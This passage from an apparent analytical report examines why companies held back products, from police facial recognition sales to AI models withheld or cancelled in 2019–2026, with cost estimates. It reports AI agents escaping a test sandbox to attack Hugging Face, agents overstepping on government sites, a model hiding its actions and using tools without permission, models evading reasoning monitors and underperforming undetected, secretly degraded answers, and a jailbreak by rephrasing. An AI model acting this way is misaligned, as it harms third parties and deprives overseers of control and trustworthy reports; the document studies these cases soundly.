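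Microsoft tightened its policy in June 2022, requiring new customers to apply before using its facial recognition and giving existing ones a year to win approval, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In May 2024 it extended the ban on American police to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. It also barred police worldwide from using that service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, according to Quartz. Microsoft's policy page still prohibits use "by or for U.S. police departments" and again does not mention federal agencies.

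IBM's promise looks weakest. In July 2023 it won a contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's interior ministry, according to the award notice (Home Office, 2023). The contract was worth £54.7 million ($69.8 million). Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the platform would begin with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration and finally for law enforcement. These would be one-to-many searches. In September 2020 IBM had called such systems the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

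IBM's spokesman replied that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, and that the British system could not take in video, which it would need to pick faces out of a crowd. The lack of video is a real difference, and a system built for one customer may comply with the wording of IBM's 2020 promise, but the system is much harder to reconcile with the reasons IBM gave for that promise. In 2018, the ACLU had been worried about exactly this kind of use, in which police run one-to-many searches on still photographs.

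Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. The police reform bill of June 2020 would have limited federal use of facial recognition and banned it on police body cameras (Michigan Public, 2020), but it did not become law. A later bill to regulate police use went to committee in July 2025 and stayed there (LegiScan, *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*, 2025). In September 2026 a group of Democrats reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). More has happened in the states, where 23 had passed laws restricting facial recognition by August 2025 (Loyola University Chicago, *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement*), although some of these laws mainly restrict companies.

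### Who kept selling

Smith had warned in 2020 that if the responsible companies all left, they would cede the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand". Clearview AI, a start-up that had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web, said within days that it would keep selling to police. NEC, the Japanese company that supplied London's Metropolitan Police, also kept selling to American police forces. So did specialists such as Idemia, a French biometrics company.

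Six years later Clearview was still winning federal customers. ICE signed a contract with it in September 2025. A year after that, the Interior Department bought its software to look for missing people, crime victims and suspects (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*).

There is no national count of police searches, so nobody can say exactly how much use has changed since 2020, but the available evidence suggests it has grown. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI for 2025, some involving facial recognition, up from 19 the year before, according to FedScoop. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a June 2026 Homeland Security document described plans to give local police the face-matching app that immigration agents use. False matches have also continued. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*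 (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed wrongful arrest suits in Maryland in April 2026 and in Florida in June.

The withdrawals may have slowed the spread of facial recognition for a year or two, or made city councils more willing to pass bans. But a police department that wanted the technology in 2021 could buy it, and Amazon and Microsoft had never been the only suppliers.

### The four tests

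All three decisions were largely voluntary. A handful of cities, including San Francisco, had banned government use of facial recognition, but everywhere else the companies could legally have kept selling it to police.

The companies gave up little revenue, for the reasons already given. Whether they acted early depends on what counts as proof of harm. The technology's bias had been public for more than two years, and campaigners had been asking companies to stop selling it to police since 2018. But when the companies made their announcements, the public did not yet know of any American whom police had wrongly arrested because of a false match. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had arrested in January 2020, told his story on 24 June, about two weeks later. The companies were early by the standard of Vioxx or CFCs.

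Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions have also lasted surprisingly long. Amazon's one-year pause has lasted more than six years, and Microsoft still refuses to sell because its condition hasn't been met. IBM's withdrawal lasted three years if the Home Office contract counts as a return, but nobody outside IBM can settle that without knowing what the company meant by "general purpose".

### Restraint as a way of influencing the law

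The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that firms restrain themselves to keep the public from demanding a law, an explanation that doesn't depend on conscience or customers. In their model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Members of the public see this and decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the government sets a rule that reflects the pressure from both sides.

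Suppose a group of factories pollutes a town. A law limiting the pollution would be worth $5 million to the residents and cost the factories $8 million. The residents would have to spend $3 million campaigning for it, and they would do so because they would come out $2 million ahead. Now suppose the factories first voluntarily cut some of their pollution, which costs them $2 million and is worth $2.5 million to the town. The law would then add only $2.5 million of benefit, less than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign. The factories save $6 million, and the residents are $500,000 better off than if they had campaigned and won.

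This works only if organising costs neither too much nor too little. If a campaign cost the residents $6 million, they would never start one, and the factories could pollute without fear. If it cost almost nothing, the factories would have to offer nearly everything the law would demand, so they might as well risk facing the law instead.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the American government did not regulate at the time. Emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The economists used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and emissions were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. They allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join, but states with many conservationists may differ in other ways that are not in the data.

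The timing of the facial recognition decisions fits this theory well. IBM addressed its letter to the sponsors of the police reform bill on the day they introduced it, according to News India Times' *CEO of IBM Arvind Krishna tells Congress*. Amazon wrote that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge," and it offered to help.

Yet the model describes firms trying to avoid a law, and these companies were asking for one. A related idea fits better, that firms restrain themselves to weaken a coming law. Nearly 20 cities had banned government use by 2021, and a national law that allowed police use with safeguards could have reopened the market on terms the companies could accept. The ACLU accused Microsoft of backing bills in several states that would "legitimize and expand" police use. Crockford and Takei wrote that technology companies had spent millions lobbying Congress for rules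 unlike those that civil rights groups wanted. The companies very likely acted in part to shape the law.

The model also assumes that the restraint is binding, as when a factory installs cleaner equipment, and that every firm restrains itself equally. Neither was true in 2020. Amazon could have ended its moratorium at will, and Clearview made no promise. The public therefore had little reason to stop campaigning, and the ACLU kept pressing for bans.

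The stronger evidence against the theory is that Amazon extended its moratorium after 2020, even though the threat of a strict federal law had faded. A company that had stopped selling only to influence Congress would have had no reason to do that.

Conscience explains some of these decisions. Microsoft refused the Californian request before a refusal would have won public approval, and Google held its product back when its rivals did not, although some of its employees had opposed police use. Conscience is a poor explanation for Amazon's decision, because the company knew as much about Rekognition's errors in February 2020, when Jassy was defending police sales, as it did in June. Floyd's murder may have sincerely changed minds at Amazon, but it also made the public less willing to accept those sales.

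Concern for reputation explains more of the facts. It explains why the three announcements came within four days, and why the companies made promises about the police, who were then in the news, but said little about federal agencies or foreign governments. It can also explain why Amazon and Microsoft have not resumed sales to the police, which would bring a week of bad headlines and very little revenue.

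So little money was involved that a weak motive was enough, whether it was conscience, reputation or concern about what Congress might do. The case can't show how any of the three companies would have behaved if the police had been a major customer. IBM accepted the Home Office contract, which was the only large sale with a published price.

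## Which AI models were withheld and later released?

Amazon and Microsoft gave up very little by refusing to sell facial recognition to the police. A frontier AI developer that holds back its best model could lose far more, because the model is its main product. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Nine weeks later it put a model of the same class on general sale. Two developers had made similar decisions before, with much less money at stake.

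### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing prose. It initially withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to generate fake text, according to Fortune. OpenAI immediately released a version less than a tenth of the full size, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI almost nothing because it was not selling GPT-2 and eventually gave it away.

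Anthropic says it began training the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, mainly because it worried that a release would speed up the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. It said the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. ChatGPT had already sped up the race, so Anthropic had less reason to wait.

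The delay may have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. But hardly anyone expected that in mid-2022, so Anthropic probably did not think it was giving up that much.

### What Anthropic held back in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In an Anthropic test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for the company's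 earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic feared that criminals or hostile states would use such a model against banks, hospitals and power grids. It set up a scheme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), five times the price of Opus 4.6.

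Mythos Preview was a restricted release from the start. Anthropic said in April that it wanted to eventually offer models of this class to all its users, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

### What changed in nine weeks

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

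The underlying model was no less dangerous than before. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable differs in its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each request. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or to be part of an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

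In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on these safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did make progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

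The safeguards may have gone from not existing on 2 June to being ready on 9 June partly because Anthropic lowered its standard. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it launched were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal. They sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model, although fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard. But Anthropic later said that it and outside testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so it must have had a fairly good idea on 2 June of how well they worked.

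Anthropic's circumstances had changed too. The Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though many were still unfixed. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was cheaper to run. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

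### What the wait cost

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while its best model was not generally available. Its run rate, which projects a year's revenue from current sales, rose from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026). Revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to investor documents described by Lipschultz and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*.

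These figures show that Anthropic could afford to wait, but not how much more it would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone. It supplied Mythos to about 50 organisations for most of the nine weeks, and wrote on 2 June that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced security tools. Most of those it turned away could still buy Opus, so Anthropic lost only the difference between what they would have spent on Mythos and what they spent on its other models.

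By a rough estimate, withholding the model cost Anthropic about $450 million. Its second-quarter revenue works out at about $8 billion over nine weeks. If customers had moved a tenth of their work from Opus to the new model at twice the price, the ratio Anthropic later set for Fable 5, revenue would have been 10%, or $800 million, higher. If half of that had gone on computing, Anthropic would have given up $400 million of profit. Supplying free use to its partners might have cost another $50 million.

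The share of work that would have moved is a guess. At 3% the total would be $170 million, and at 30% it would be $1.25 billion. Mythos Preview's actual price was five times that of Opus, so each customer who switched would have brought in more revenue, but fewer would have switched.

The lower figures seem more likely given what happened after the release. Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third quarter, but revenue growth slowed from 143% to about 46%, and revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames several things for the slowdown, including customers' dislike of other Claude models, Fable's rules on storing customer data and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that Fable sold poorly, but there is no sign that large numbers of customers had been waiting for it.

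The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic might have lost by releasing Mythos without safeguards. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If a major cyberattack using Mythos would have cut that value by 5%, avoiding a 1% chance of such an attack was worth about $480 million. On those assumptions, Anthropic came out slightly ahead by waiting, so a company that cared only about money would have waited too.

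### Was Anthropic short of computers?

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that the accusation had grown louder as Claude became less reliable. Anthropic replied that its only motive was safety.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Anthropic. A draft blog post, which the company accidentally made public before the April announcement, described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The Information quoted the draft in a report on Anthropic's shortage of servers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first and said any extension would depend on capacity.

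In late April, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a lack of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Compute is not a constraint". But the spokesperson was responding about those 70 companies, and serving them is much easier than serving everyone.

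Limited capacity would explain why Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview cheaply to all its subscribers in April, but not why it refused to sell the model at a high price to anyone willing to pay. When capacity was limited for Fable 5, the company charged for each use and kept the model out of most subscriptions. With Mythos Preview, it turned away paying customers and gave free use to organisations that maintain important software, which suggests that safety was part of the reason for restricting access.

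Capacity and safety probably both constrained the release, and the limited capacity meant Anthropic gave up less revenue by waiting for safeguards. If it needed the nine weeks to make the model cheaper to run, waiting cost it little. If its computers were already full, it could have run Mythos for new customers only by serving fewer existing ones, so the $450 million estimate is too high.

### Was it marketing?

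A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. The claim is easy to make and hard for outsiders to test, because they can't buy the product. People accused OpenAI of promoting GPT-2 this way, and the same accusation was made again over Mythos.

Even a small improvement in Anthropic's reputation could have repaid the cost of waiting. A 0.05% rise in a $965 billion valuation is worth more than $450 million. The company's valuation more than doubled between February and May, but its revenue more than tripled in about the same period, which is enough to explain the increase.

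There is good evidence that the danger was real, which weakens the marketing charge. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Simon Willison agreed that such claims are a good way to create buzz but judged the caution warranted. He traced the OpenBSD repair in the public code and found that the surrounding lines were 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used pieces of free software, who said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from mostly rubbish to often very good. Those reports came from models already on sale, so it was reasonable to worry about a much better one.

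Anthropic had also made its claims easier to check than a publicity stunt would require. It gave the model to dozens of outside organisations, including Google, a rival with good reason to complain if the danger was invented. For flaws that hadn't yet been fixed, it published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints of a hidden document, so it could later prove what it had found and when.

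Publicity could still have been one of the motives. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* described the timing of the release as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact". But Anthropic remained cautious after it had received the publicity. It sold Fable 5 with filters that blocked harmless requests, which annoyed customers and did not help the model's reputation for being powerful.

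### Copying, and Ben Thompson's argument

Withholding a model also protects it from distillation, in which rivals ask a model large numbers of questions and train their own on the answers. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that distillation threatens the whole business, because developers spend billions on models that cheaper copies, mostly Chinese, soon turn into commodities.

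Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier to prevent distillation. At first, the model also secretly gave less useful answers when customers asked for help building cutting-edge AI, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but the policy also hampered its competitors. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that developers and researchers were furious. Anthropic then quickly changed the system to tell users whenever it blocked a request or passed it to a weaker model.

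The risk of copying is only a moderately convincing explanation for the nine weeks. Restricting Mythos Preview to known partners made it harder to copy, but selling it to any established company that passed an identity check would have done so too. Anthropic also exposed the model to the same risk in June, with a new filter as its main protection.

Thompson argues more broadly that Anthropic's safety policies keep turning out to be good for business, though he thinks the company sincerely believes in its safety mission. Fable 5 came with a rule that Anthropic would store all business customers' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks. Anthropic says it will not train models on the data, but Thompson suspects that it eventually will, because records of real use are so valuable. He also expects the company to restrict direct access to its models in the name of safety, which would steer customers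 towards its own products. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right.

Thompson's account fits Mythos well. Waiting avoided a possible catastrophe, impressed customers, kept the model away from anyone who might copy it and gave Anthropic time to cut running costs. Apart from delaying sales, the wait doesn't seem to have clearly harmed any of the company's commercial interests.

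A weakness of the argument is that someone can find a business advantage in almost any decision afterwards. The data rule is a good test. Thompson saw it as a future source of training data. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the rule carried "real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the weak third quarter. The rule will have been a real sacrifice if Anthropic keeps its promise not to train on the data, but Thompson will have been right if it breaks that promise.

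### The government order of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Customers use the models over the internet, so Anthropic could withdraw them completely without collecting anything.

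The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to press accounts cited by Fortune (2026), they got the model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, which makes it plausible that it acted out of genuine alarm.

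Anthropic thought the alarm was misplaced. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. The company said that if everyone had to withdraw products over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it reported that government researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them extremely strong.

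The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government early access to important new models and to share information about jailbreaks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

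This withdrawal was not voluntary, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order that it publicly opposed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily before the order. Thompson asked why a company that had called Mythos so dangerous would then fight a government that wanted to restrict it. Anthropic answered that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and the letter it received had given no details of the danger.

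That is a consistent position, and Anthropic may well have been right about the jailbreak. Still, the two episodes show that Anthropic will hold a model back on its own judgement but resist doing so on someone else's. Merck and Procter & Gamble also trusted their own studies over their critics'. Anthropic had far more at stake in June, with a flagship product on sale and a stock market listing approaching.

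### How the cases score

| Case | Free? | Costly? | Early? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Almost nine months |
| First Claude, 2022 | Yes | Perhaps very, in hindsight | Yes | Several months |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes at first, less so later | Up to a few hundred million dollars, possibly nothing | Yes | Nine weeks for the model class |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No | Unknown | Yes | 19 days |

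No regulator had forbidden Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview in April, and according to LLM Stats, the company's decision to withhold it did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models. Anthropic had loosened those rules in February by dropping a promise to pause unilaterally. From late April the White House was pressing the company not to widen access, so the later weeks of restraint were not entirely its own choice.

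In the three voluntary cases, the companies acted at an earlier stage than in any of the recalls. Johnson & Johnson acted after seven deaths and Merck after years of heart attacks, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos before the public could use it. It could act this early because it had tested the model for hacking ability before launch.

Anthropic's restraint has lasted longer than nine weeks. Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's abilities, but Anthropic still reserves the full hacking abilities for approved users. Eight months after the first announcement, the model's latest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. They pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the original price, so running costs are no longer a good explanation for restricting access.

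## What did OpenAI give up by delaying one model and cancelling another?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do with it, but OpenAI's decisions later in 2026 began with an attack by its own models. In July, some OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) escaped from the isolated environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test. Without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, delayed its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and cancelled that model's successor.

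### Astra's delay

OpenAI first paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring of them, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and restarted the main one only on 28 August. Those runs were for later versions of Astra, so the longest hold affected products OpenAI was not yet ready to sell.

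The pause made national news on 18 August, including ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), Heath added that the company was moving resources towards safety.

Astra's hacking ability had meanwhile become a separate problem. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported. The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous models. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

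After further tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first of its models to reach that level. In one test, Astra built an attack on a well-protected browser that let it run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged that the safeguards were now good enough for a release.

Some of those safeguards were aimed at criminals. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse.

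The other safeguards were against Astra itself. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks, and the model could cheat by attacking the systems around them. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra was also harder to monitor, which makes that result less reassuring. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

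OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Google and Anthropic also reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

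The delay lasted 27 days, counting from the 7 August announcement. The effective delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI had not given a release date and may have spent part of that time on work it would have done anyway. It could also have been longer, since the training pause may already have set OpenAI back by up to two weeks.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Education Department data, though they gathered only public information. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that within hours OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. The company said it would resume only when confident that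 it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

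*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at being honest about its own actions and at staying within what the user had authorised. The model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

The two failings are worse together. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear out old files on a shared drive. An agent that oversteps might also delete a colleague's folder. The manager can restore the folder that afternoon if the agent reports the deletion, but if the agent hides it, nobody may look for the folder until the backups are gone too.

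The outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news", but said that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that OpenAI could train a model to do better on the two tests without fixing the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and wanted enforceable rules from governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

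### Its replacement

GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI mainly advertised improvements in usefulness and price. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

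Its safety results were less impressive. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. On most tests of whether it behaved as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz considers even the similar scores a bad sign, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

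OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra, then released a replacement, GPT-6.2, that was also less honest on at least one related measure. The two decisions could both reflect the same standard, because GPT-6.2's decline may have been much smaller and failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. GPT-6.2 also seems to have avoided GPT-6.1's other failing, since its scores held up on tests of long tasks. But OpenAI may have lowered its standard, and outsiders can't rule that out without knowing GPT-6.1's scores and the standard it had to meet.

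### What the delay and the cancellation cost

OpenAI kept selling its older models throughout, so it lost only the extra sales a better model would have brought. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% from mid-October until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it a month later. For every $1 billion of monthly sales, cancelling it would have cost $50 million of revenue, or $25 million of profit if half of that revenue would have gone on computing, the share assumed earlier for Mythos. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter sales, about $5.6 billion a month, would have given up about $140 million of profit. GPT-6 Astra was a bigger advance. If it would have raised sales by 20%, delaying it by 27 days would have cost the same company about $500 million of profit.

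These estimates are only illustrative because the percentages are guesses, and they are probably too high. By 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). As with Mythos, a shortage of computers reduces the revenue lost to a delay. A product that is cheaper to run would be an exception, because it frees up computers for more customers. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as efficient as GPT-6.2, cancelling it may have cost OpenAI more than the estimate.

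Anthropic, Meta and Google used the time to update their leading models, and all three announced the updates in the week of Astra's release. Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its competitors. There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers as a result. Mowshowitz thinks competition from Astra even contributed to Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter, although OpenAI delayed the model that same quarter.

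Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra removed the most capable model from OpenAI's autumn range, but the company still had other products to sell. It had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. The day after the cancellation, it updated GPT-6 Astra's system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by that model (OpenAI, 2026). By mid-November it had released two more models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026).

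The safeguards may cost OpenAI more than the delay. OpenAI monitors every Astra task that involves software tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and it warned customers that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. The delay ended after a few weeks, but the monitoring continues and uses computers that could otherwise serve the customers OpenAI was turning away.

### Was GPT-6.1 Astra just a bad product?

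An agent that misreports its work is no use to a customer, so perhaps OpenAI simply declined to sell a faulty product. Baronchelli made a similar point, though as praise, when he said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

The objection is about half right. Dishonesty mainly hurts the user, who pays for work that the agent has not done. A business that catches its agent inventing results will probably cancel its subscription. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it stopped before tasks were finished, so customers do notice some faults of this kind. (OpenAI thought some of these reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.)

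But unlike a driver whose brakes fail, a user whom an agent successfully deceives doesn't notice. In Klein and Leffler's theory, reputation keeps sellers honest only if buyers eventually find out about poor quality. A model's extra persistence is obvious on the first day, but its dishonesty may stay hidden for months, so a company could profit for some time from selling a model with both. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which left out more obstacles than its predecessor did. This suggests that a decline in honesty does not by itself make a model unsellable.

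The objection is even weaker for the second failing, because overstepping often hurts someone other than the customer. If a shopper asks an agent for the cheapest flight and the agent bypasses an airline's limit on automated searches, the shopper gets a bargain and the airline pays for the extra traffic. Hugging Face was not the customer when agents attacked it. Some buyers would prefer an agent that will do anything to finish a task, much as police departments could want facial recognition that sometimes put strangers at risk.

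The fear of another incident gave OpenAI a different commercial reason to hold the model back. It had just told the public about its agents' behaviour on government websites. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then done something similar in a customer's account, lawyers could have shown a jury OpenAI's own tests, in which the model was more deceptive than the one already on sale. Merck would have faced the same difficulty if it had kept selling Vioxx after its placebo trial. California did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. A month of slightly higher sales was small compared with what OpenAI could have lost in a lawsuit over a second incident.

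### Does keeping a model in the building make it safe?

Johnson & Johnson destroyed the Tylenol it recalled, so those capsules could no longer poison anyone. But a developer that withholds a model still has it and can use it internally.

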